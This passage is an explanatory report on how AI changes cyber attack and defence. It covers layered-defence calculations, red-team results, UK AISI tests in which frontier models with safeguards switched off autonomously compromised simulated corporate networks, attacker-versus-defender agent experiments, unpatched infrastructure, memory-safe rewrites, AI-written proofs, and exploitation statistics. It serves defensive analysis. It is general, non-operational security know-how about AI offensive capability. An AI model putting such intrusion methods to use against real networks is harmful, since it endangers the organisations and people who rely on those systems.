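A computer worm attacks every target the same way, so its attempts against any one target usually all fail or all succeed. AI agents could try something different each time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how much extra defence this would require.

Suppose a target has n layers, and each fails against a given attack with probability p. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets through all of them with probability p^n and is stopped with probability 1 − p^n. The chance that the target stops all of N independent attacks is (1 − p^n)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

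1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In Lohn's example, each layer of defence is weak and fails 43% of the time. Ten layers together let through about one attack in 4,600, so five attacks have roughly a 0.1% chance of a break-in. A million attacks would almost certainly break through, with about 216 successes on average, but the defender needs far fewer than a million times as many layers to counter them.

| Independent attacks | Layers that keep the chance of a break-in at about 0.1% |
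|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 1 million | 25 |
| 1 billion | 33 |

Each new layer multiplies the number of attacks the target can withstand by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Making the layers more reliable also helps. Ten layers could hold off a million attacks if each layer failed 13% of the time instead of 43%.

Still, 25 layers is a lot, and each one costs money or gets in the way of somebody's work. A bank can probably put that many between an intruder and its payment system, but a school with a part-time technician can't. Lohn also acknowledges that a program exposed directly to the internet may have very few layers.

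### Speed, and attackers who learn

Layers that don't stop an intruder can also help by delaying them until somebody notices. Suppose each layer takes τ hours to overcome, and defenders detect intruders at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), and the chance of getting through all n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), which replaces p^n in the formula.

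If AI makes both sides ten times faster, λ rises tenfold and τ falls tenfold, so λτ stays the same. Attackers can make ten times as many attacks in the same time, but two or three more layers offset this. If only the attackers become faster, λτ falls and every layer gets weaker. The table shows this for a target with 20 layers where λτ starts at 1.

| Change in speed | Attacks | Chance that at least one succeeds |
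|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 0.2% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 10 million | 2% |
| Attackers alone twice as fast | 2 million | Almost certain |
| Defenders alone twice as fast | 1 million | About 1 in 235 billion |

So a modest lead in speed matters far more than a large speed-up that both sides share. Lohn doesn't predict who will get the lead. Much of an attack is already as fast as it can be, because programs do the scanning and the network limits how fast stolen files can move. Defenders can also slow attacks deliberately, for example by limiting downloads or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

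These calculations assume that attackers learn nothing from failure, which favours the defender. Lohn also considers attackers who can reliably get past a layer once they have beaten it, and so can work through the layers one at a time. With 15 layers that each take 20 attempts on average, an attacker who learns nothing would need about 3 × 10^19 attempts, while one who learns would fail about 285 times before getting through.

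The defender can still stop the attacker by noticing one of those failures, throwing the attacker out and repairing the layers. Lohn calculates that if defenders notice 5% of attempts, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers will break in. That figure is much too low because the calculation assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times. Some will fail fewer times, and they are the most likely to stay unnoticed. Accounting for this variation, the chance of passing one layer undetected is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or 51%. The chance of passing all 15 is about 1 in 22,000, so at least one of 100,000 attackers would almost certainly succeed.

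Lohn's general conclusion still holds, since 22 layers would bring the risk back under 5%. Better detection would reduce the risk even more. If defenders noticed 10% of attempts, the original 15 layers would keep the risk to about 1%. If they noticed only 1%, about 7% of all attackers would get through.

### One account that opens every layer

The defence also depends on the layers failing separately, but in real networks they often fail together. An administrator, or anyone who steals an administrator's account, can usually move between parts of the network, change other people's access rights and switch off the monitoring. If one attack in a million obtains such an account, a million attacks have a 63% chance of causing at least one break-in, and adding layers does not reduce that chance.

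A flaw in a security product causes a different problem, because every attacker who knows about it can use it. Attackers often target firewalls, and the hackers who used the PHP flaws in October compromised 24 of them. Adding a security product also adds software that may contain flaws, which can give attackers another way in.

CISA tested this in 2026 by having one team of its own staff act as intruders and attack two American organisations at once, a government services body and a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the results. A SOC is a security operations centre, whose staff watch for intruders. At one organisation, staff took affected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The attacking team read the security staff's email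 to check whether they had noticed anything.

The team nevertheless took over the whole Windows domain, which controls who can log in to what, at both organisations, and reached the systems that each had named as its most sensitive. Quickly disconnecting a few machines was evidently not enough to stop it. The team got into the government services body through a web application that still had its original passwords, and later found more passwords stored in readable form on an administrator's computer. Changing the original passwords and deleting the stored ones would have taken very little effort.

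Owners can make layers more independent by splitting an administrator's powers among several accounts and requiring a physical key to use them. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, recommends separating privileges in this way so that breaking into one machine doesn't give an intruder access to everything else. The advice is decades old, but Irregular repeats it because many organisations have relied on skilled attackers being too scarce to bother with them.

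### Networks with nobody watching

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get through a simulated network without human help, given a starting point inside it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI later found that a newer version of the model could also complete *Cooling Tower*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes *Cooling Tower* as a simulation of industrial controls.

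AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, *Zero Energy*, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended practices and contains no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December.

| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
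| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

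The models had several advantages that criminals normally lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than intended. Most importantly, there were no active defenders to throw them out, and an attacker who learns from each failure will eventually get through any number of layers if nobody intervenes. The test shows how long good layers delay a very capable attacker when nobody responds, and how cheap the attempt has become. It is little evidence of whether a closely monitored network would have kept the models out.

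Fifteen hours is plenty of time for an alert security team to respond, since one of the organisations in CISA's test reacted within minutes. But an attack on an office that nobody watches at night could go unnoticed, because if it began when the staff left at 5 p.m., it would finish at about 8:24 the next morning.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the results by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure is more realistic for most of them. An owner can often take a forgotten server off the internet in an afternoon, and remote attackers can then no longer reach it.

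Most attackers don't yet have a model this good without its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on The Last Ones. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model might complete it around the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps, so this date is a guess. Price is less of an obstacle. A long run on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models didn't get as far as the best ones.

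### Tests with a defender present

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for both attack and defence. An agent first attacked a set of simulated networks with no defending agent. The researchers then repeated the attack on some of these networks after adding a defending agent, which could tighten security settings, look for the intruder and respond.

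The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with one. In two networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, the best arrangement of defenders cut the attacker's success from 100% to 0%. In a military exercise, the defender reduced the number of machines captured from all 16 to none. A simulated company was harder to protect, but the defender still slowed the attacker to a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

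Alias2-mini, a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers, captured only 1 target out of 27 on one network and none on others when attacking. But it defended the simpler networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Closing known gaps seems to take less skill than finding a way in, which is encouraging for organisations without access to the strongest models.

But alias2-mini failed in the simulated company. It detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus left in place. Then it left the stolen passwords unchanged and locked itself out of the machines it was protecting. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Detecting the attacker sooner didn't help because the response was wrong, and the attacker again used stolen accounts to get past the other layers of defence.

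There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Many of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. The sessions on the simpler networks lasted only an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed most of a day for Zero Energy. Both sides also used weaker models than those of December. The most important difference from a real company is that a simulated one has no employees, so a defending agent can shut off half the services without anyone complaining.

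Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that progress in AI will help the attacking and defending agents equally, since both draw on the same models. In Lohn's terms, that would leave λτ unchanged. The suggestion is plausible as far as the agents' skill is concerned, but it assumes that owners will let the defending agent act as freely as the attacking one does.

### Letting AI act on an alarm

Most owners can't do that yet, according to Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Like a patch, a defensive action is harder to check than an exploit, since when no attack is detected, the defences may have held or the intruder may have gone unnoticed. Defenders also work on live systems, where a mistaken firewall rule can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. Chismon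 wrote that board members may see little difference between the two, except that they can't complain to the attacker.

This is a strong argument against handing everything to an agent, but it applies more to some actions than to others. The NCSC suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. Disconnecting one office laptop for ten minutes does well on all of these, while disconnecting the monitors in an intensive care ward does badly on most. An organisation could automate the laptop disconnection today and still have a person decide about the monitors, which would raise λ on the machines where intruders usually start.

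Sorting alarms is another job that AI can do without touching a live system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gets 2,000 alarms a day and a person needs five minutes to investigate each. That is 167 hours of work a day, enough for about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with only three people has to ignore most alarms or make its detectors less sensitive. If a model could investigate all 2,000 and pass on the 50 most serious, three people could handle those in under an hour and a half, and the company could make its detectors more sensitive. However, the model could dismiss an alarm that matters. Irregular also expects attackers' activity to increase the number of alarms.

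AI can also look for weak layers before an attack. AISI had AI agents do this on a separate copy of its own research platform, so they couldn't disrupt anyone's work. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, as if an intruder had taken over that researcher's machine, and tried to gain more rights. This answers much of Chismon's objection, because the defender is doing an attacker's job, which has clear signs of success, and people can review each change before making it on the real system.

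Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November the NCSC found attacks by AI agents easy to spot. The agents search exhaustively and set off alarms as they go. The NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier, and AISI's tests provide little evidence on this because they don't penalise a model for triggering alarms. Martin also reports that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

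### Equipment that will never get a patch

Some machines are never patched. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call delays in patching "patch lag", which is their main reason for thinking that AI favours attackers against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. They accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, can be resilient. But infrastructure may go unpatched for years or even decades because it has to run without interruption, its developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version.

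This convincingly explains why patches don't arrive. Hospitals have the same problem. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years, far longer than most manufacturers support their software. In April 2024 the manufacturer D-Link said it would not fix a serious flaw in several old storage devices and told owners to replace the devices.

The argument's weaker step is from an unpatched flaw to a successful attack, because an attacker also has to reach the machine, and its owner can prevent that without changing the old software. A water company can put its pumps on a separate network, connected to the office by a device that passes data only from the pumps to the office. Managers can then read the pressure in the pipes, but nobody can send the pumps a command from the office, including an attacker who has broken into its network. If the pumps need commands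 from outside, a modern computer in front of them can check each command and block any that would be dangerous.

Isolation makes systems harder to maintain. An engineer who used to adjust the pumps from home now has to drive to them, and somebody has to carry updates in by hand. People get tired of this and add a temporary connection, which then stays for years. Even complete isolation can fail against a determined government, as it did when Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant that had no internet connection.

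Owners also have to trust the separation when something goes wrong. In May 2021 criminals used a single stolen password to enter the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and locked computers there. The company couldn't be sure the criminals hadn't reached the controls, so it shut down the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. With a separation its engineers trusted, the company might have kept the pipeline running.

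Replacement removes the problem but is often far more expensive. An MRI scanner costs around a million pounds, and few hospitals will scrap a working one because its computer runs an old version of Windows. The cost of longer support falls somewhere in between. In 2014 the British government paid Microsoft about £5.5 million for one more year of patches for Windows XP and some other old products across the public sector. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 in October 2025, but businesses can buy up to three more years of support at $61 per computer for the first year, with the price doubling each year. All three years cost $427 per computer, a good part of the price of a new one. Owners whose supplier no longer exists can't buy longer support from it at all.

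| Equipment | Most realistic protection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial controls | Separate network, with checks on every command | Remote access that people add later |
| Medical scanners | Separate network until the scanner wears out | Doctors need the images quickly |
| Abandoned routers and storage devices | Replacement | Owners don't know that support has ended |

The cheapest devices may be the hardest to protect. A power company has engineers who can separate a network, while the owner of a nine-year-old home router probably doesn't know about its manufacturer's support policy. A new router costs less than a hundred dollars, but somebody has to tell the owner to buy one. Internet providers could help more than AI could, since many of them supply the routers and could send replacements.

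Attacks on infrastructure are becoming more practical. Slayton argued from Stuxnet that sabotage is expensive because it takes detailed knowledge of the plant. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower suggests that AI can supply some of that knowledge, though Cooling Tower is a simulation and much simpler than a real power station. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and says years of "tech on the cheap" have left old weaknesses for AI to find.

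Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should restrict access to AI that could carry out such attacks. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best models, restrictions alone would give infrastructure owners about that much time to prepare. They could find and remove unneeded connections, and perhaps separate the most dangerous controls from the office network, but they would need far longer to replace the controls of a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that replacing even one damaged transformer can take years.

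## Writing software with fewer flaws

Mozilla redesigned part of Firefox in a way that made one attack technique useless. Developers can sometimes use redesign to eliminate a whole kind of flaw, so that attackers have no flaws of that kind to find and owners have none to patch.

### Languages that rule out memory errors

A *memory error* is a mistake that makes a program read or write in the wrong part of the computer's memory, for example by storing an eleventh item in a space meant for ten, or by using a space it has already given up. An attacker who can influence what the program writes there may be able to take over the program. C and C++, which most browsers and operating systems are written in, leave it to the programmer to avoid such mistakes. According to Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), memory errors had made up almost the same share of catalogued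 flaws for more than a decade, despite the tools and training meant to prevent them.

A *memory-safe* language prevents memory errors automatically. Java checks each access while the program runs and reclaims unused memory, which slows the program somewhat. Rust, a newer alternative to C and C++, does more of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program) tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data, and rejects any program that might use the data after giving it up. If a Rust program tries to write past the end of a list, it stops, which is much less harmful than letting an attacker take control.

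Programmers who need to control hardware or call C code can mark a passage of Rust as *unsafe*, which relaxes some of the checks. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's phone operating system, is in such passages.

Android provides the best evidence that switching to memory-safe languages reduces vulnerabilities. Its developers began writing new code in these languages around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of its vulnerabilities. The share was 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024) and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

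These figures also imply that other kinds of flaw rose from about 70 a year to more than 100. Android grew during this time, and researchers may have looked harder for other flaws as memory errors became scarce. The change still improved security a lot, because memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to exploit remotely.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-related vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google has found one, which it fixed before release. That count will probably rise, since the Rust code is new and people can take years to find a flaw. But even if the Rust code contains 50 such flaws, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

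AI tools will probably find some of these flaws. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes memory errors that Microsoft researchers found with AI in Rust's core and standard libraries. Code with no unsafe passages of its own could trigger some of these errors. Nearly every Rust program uses these libraries, so a flaw in them can affect a lot of software, but one fix repairs it for everyone who rebuilds their program.

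Using Rust, the safer language, doesn't seem to slow Google's engineers down. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers undo medium-sized and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain this.

### Why it helps to change only the new code

Memory errors in Android fell even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, because old code had already lost most of its flaws. In Google's simulation, a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average, and the share left after t years is e^(−t/2.5). Half are gone after about 21 months, and new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The ratio falls to 3.4 with the longer lifetimes that a 2022 study measured in open-source projects.

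Those lifetimes were calculated only from flaws that somebody found. Some of the bugs found in Firefox in 2026 were far older, so old code may contain more flaws than the curve suggests. This is a reason to keep searching old code, but it doesn't weaken the case for writing new code in a safe language.

The same curve is an argument against rewriting old code. Suppose memory errors make up 70% of the flaws in new C code, the industry norm according to Google, and a Rust rewrite avoids all of them but has as many other flaws as new C code. The rewrite then starts with 30% as many flaws as new C code. By Google's curve, C code falls to that level in three years without a rewrite, so rewriting anything older would at first increase the number of flaws, though most of the new ones would be less dangerous.

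Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced a set of basic tools written in C with a Rust version. Security auditors found 113 issues in the Rust version over two rounds, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*. Seven of the first 73 were critical (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* reports that 44 of the flaws received CVE numbers and that none of these was a memory error, while the C originals continued to have memory errors. Some of the new flaws were small changes to behaviour that other people's programs relied on. Ubuntu's April 2026 release still used the C tools for copying, moving and deleting files.

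### Translating old code with AI

A close translation should keep more of what maintainers have learned than a fresh rewrite does. The largest public example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026, about 64 copies of a Claude model translated 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is partly an advertisement, but the code is public, and Willison (2026) found signs in July that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

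The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and the new version corrects 128 bugs in the old one. In one case Claude copied a mistake from the Zig code that made the program go one place past the end of a list. The Rust version crashed there instead of overwriting other data.

Claude also introduced memory errors of its own, in code that the compiler accepted. Other copies of Claude caught them, because Sumner had two copies review every change without seeing the first copy's reasoning and told them to assume the code was wrong.

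Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing the outcome. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Few old C libraries have comparable tests.

Google used its Gemini model to translate giflib, a library of about 3,000 lines of C that reads GIF images, into Rust. Engineers corrected parts of the translation and compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images, according to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*. Six days of fuzzing then revealed a memory error that an earlier patch had introduced into the C original. When outside researchers later reported the same flaw, Google's servers were already running the Rust version. Google trusted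 the new code enough to remove a protective layer around it. This made decoding faster but left one fewer barrier if the translation has another kind of flaw.

Smaller experiments suggest that AI often needs help to finish a translation. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 2,653 C programs. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, translated 54% successfully, or 80% when it could repair its mistakes. Some kinds of flaw survived the translation. In *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), developers took 4.5 hours on average to complete translations that had failed some tests.

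IFP, an American think tank, proposes using AI to secure 100 million lines of critical code in this way. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, the AI would cost about $31 million, which a government could easily afford. But IFP expects human review to be the bottleneck. If a reviewer could check 200 lines an hour (an invented figure), reviewing all the code would take about 280 person-years. The alternative is to rely mainly on tests and AI reviewers, as Bun did, but somebody would first have to write good tests for libraries that lack them.

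### Proving that a program is correct

*Formal verification* can rule out far more than memory errors. It starts with a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A proof checker, a fairly small program that people have examined carefully, confirms each step of the proof.

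The best-known example is seL4, a small *kernel*, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. It was the first kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code was correct, according to Heiser (2026). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the proof for 8,700 lines of C had taken about 20 person-years, including the work on new methods and tools, compared with about two for the kernel itself. The proof uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. The project has since grown to about 20,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results), according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026).

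AI suits this work because the checker rejects every wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the model. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours, an average of just over five minutes each, though the hardest took 4.7 hours. An expert can take days to prove one such lemma. Claude also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries.

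People had already done much of the work by writing the statements and definitions and dividing the theory into manageable lemmas. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that the model's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases, and that it also proved 72 lemmas with no earlier proof in Lean, the language they used for that test.

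Results on seL4 itself are less complete. In April 2026, *PROMISE* reported that AI methods often proved fewer than 30% of the medium-difficulty lemmas in systems like seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports proving at best 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. The two papers used different methods and selections of theorems, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure progress. People would have to supply the missing proofs before anyone could rely on the verification as a whole.

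AI can also do more than write individual proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for one stage of a compiler while researchers gave general guidance and reviewed the result. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), a user described the program in ordinary language and AI agents wrote the code, the specification and the proof. The finished program passed all 265 of its tests. But AI had also written the tests, so if it had misunderstood the request, the program might have matched its specification and passed its tests while still doing the wrong thing.

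### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A complete specification is easy to write for a sorting program but much harder for a web browser.

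Verified code also depends on unverified code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the outside world, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

Hardware can break a proof's assumptions too. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors that could leak secrets even from correct software. The security proofs recently completed for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors come with a list of such assumptions. Proofs also don't protect a company from a thief who has a valid password, which is how criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network.

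Still, a small verified part can protect a much larger unverified system. seL4 isolates the programs running on it from each other, so an attacker who takes over one shouldn't be able to reach the others. In the mid-2010s DARPA tested this on an unmanned helicopter by giving professional attackers control of an unverified part of its computer. They could crash that part but couldn't reach the flight controls.

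### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI also adds flaws through the code it writes. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, write 1,689 programs for tasks in which security mistakes were likely. About 40% of the programs had vulnerabilities. The study didn't measure the rate for ordinary code or compare Copilot with human programmers.

Two later experiments compared people with and without an AI assistant. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related tasks in 2022. Those who could use OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, some with help from OpenAI's code-cushman-001. The students with AI made serious security mistakes at most 10% more often than the others. The tasks probably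 explain much of the difference in results, since Perry's included encryption, where a plausible answer can easily be wrong.

Tests in 2025 covered newer models but not people. In BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in building the server side of web applications, OpenAI's o1 did best, producing working programs for 62% of the tasks. The researchers could successfully attack about half of the working programs that each model wrote. The security company Veracode gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. Newer models were better at writing code that worked but hardly better at making it secure. Veracode has a commercial interest in finding flaws because it sells tools for checking code, but BaxBench also found that models often write insecure code.

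All these models are old as of December 2026, so the percentages may be much too high for current ones. The Bun project shows that developers can get safer code by having a second copy of the model look for mistakes. A memory-safe language also helps, because the compiler applies the same checks to AI's code as to a person's.

The amount of code may matter more than the flaws in each line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that American open-source contributors produced in 2024. It also cites research that found AI's code was often more complex and harder to maintain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to give defenders a larger and more complicated set of systems to protect, though AI may also help secure them.

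### When the number of flaws falls

The formula of Garfinkel and Dafoe assumes a fixed number of flaws, but real programs keep gaining and losing them. Suppose a program has S flaws, programmers add I new ones a year, and maintainers remove flaws at a yearly rate r. The number then changes by

I − rS

per year. It falls only while removal (rS) exceeds introduction (I), and it eventually settles at I/r.

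The table uses an invented program that starts with 750 flaws and gains 300 a year. Its flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, so r is 0.4 and the number of flaws is stable. The safe-language rows assume that the language prevents 70% of new flaws.

| What changes | Flaws after 5 years | Level at which they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 750 | 750 |
| Twice as much new code | 1,400 | 1,500 |
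| Removal twice as fast | 380 | 375 |
| Twice as much new code, removal twice as fast | 750 | 750 |
| New code in a safe language | 300 | 225 |
| Twice as much new code, in a safe language | 490 | 450 |

If AI doubles both the amount of code and the speed at which flaws are removed, the program is no safer than before. With a safe language, programmers could add 3.3 times as much code before the number of flaws returned to 750. Removing flaws faster lowers their number sooner than a safe language does, but maintainers have to keep it up. If they went back to their old pace after five years, the number would be more than halfway back to 750 within two more years.

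It is not clear whether most real programs are gaining or losing flaws overall. Mozilla's burst of fixes in April 2026 probably removed flaws from Firefox faster than its programmers added them, but many open-source maintainers have fallen behind on fixing the flaws that AI finds. A project that uses AI to write more code without spending more time on fixes will probably become less safe.

### Choosing between rewriting, proving and scanning

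The costs below come from very different projects, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Example of cost and time | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Safe language for new code | Less review time than C++ at Google; large effect in about five years | New code only, and mainly memory errors |
| AI translation | $165,000 and 11 days for 535,496 lines | Old code with very good tests |
| Formal verification | About 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, before AI | Small parts with a clear specification |
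| AI scanning | $66 to find 70 known flaws in eight projects, excluding the fixes | Almost any code, but only the flaws it finds |

Scanning is the obvious place to start because it is cheap to run and works on existing code. It mainly takes maintainers' time, and they have to repeat the search as the code changes. Translation and proof take more work at first but can remove flaws that nobody has found. All of these methods produce a new version that somebody must install, so they do little for old equipment already in service.

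Developers can use different methods for different parts of a program. The best candidates for rewriting are the parts that read data from strangers, because attackers can reach them most easily. Chromium's developers have replaced the parts that read PNG images, web fonts and a common data format called JSON with Rust versions, according to Vander Stoep. Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. These are small parts of a very large program, but every web page can send data to them.

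## Judging from attacks and losses who is ahead

If AI were helping attackers more than defenders, the number of exploited flaws, the number of break-ins and the damage from attacks should all be rising. If it were helping defenders more, all three should be falling, or at least growing more slowly than the number of computers and the value of what people keep on them. The number of flaws found should rise either way, because both sides use AI to search for them.

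These quantities can change independently. A maintainer may fix a newly found flaw before any attacker learns of it. An attacker may exploit a flaw on thousands of servers and then, like the PaperCut attacker, do nothing further with many of those servers.

### Twice the flaws, but not twice the attacks

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared ten years of public records. From January to October 2026, the CVE catalogue gained 89,749 flaws, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Companies and projects reported 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software, while outside organisations such as bug bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. This suggests that code owners have gained most from AI searches so far. But 70% of the credits for finding flaws went to people with no earlier credits in the catalogue, so finding flaws no longer takes much of a track record. Some people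 with similar ability may choose not to report what they find.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also covers attacks. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The monthly averages below come from Mascellino (2026), *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The n-day row is the difference between the other two rows.

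| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 | +180% |

About 60% of the increase therefore came from flaws that already had a patch. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. This fits the evidence from PaperCut, but their counts don't show how the attackers worked. Attackers also had far more published flaws to choose from, and the share they exploited fell slightly, from about 0.26% to 0.21%. Owners still have more flaws under attack to deal with, and the growth in unexploited flaws doesn't reduce that work.

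The zero-day figures extend a series that Google publishes each year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If the two studies count the same way, 2026 had reached about 88 by the end of August and will probably set a record. However, 22 of those came in August, compared with an average of about 9 a month over the previous seven months. A single attack can use three or more zero-days, so a few campaigns can change a month's total a lot.

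VulnCheck found much slower growth. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Organisations that track exploited flaws disagree even on how many there are, so the disagreement about growth is unsurprising. The figures for CISA and Flashpoint, a security company, come from Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*.

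| Counted by | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | January to June | 82 |
| Google | January to August | 141 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 |
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 |

Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, whereas VulnCheck includes old flaws whose first recorded attack is recent. A third of VulnCheck's cases are in software for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. Its data stop in June, before the jump in August. Still, both companies found that exploitation was growing more slowly than the number of catalogued flaws.

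### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

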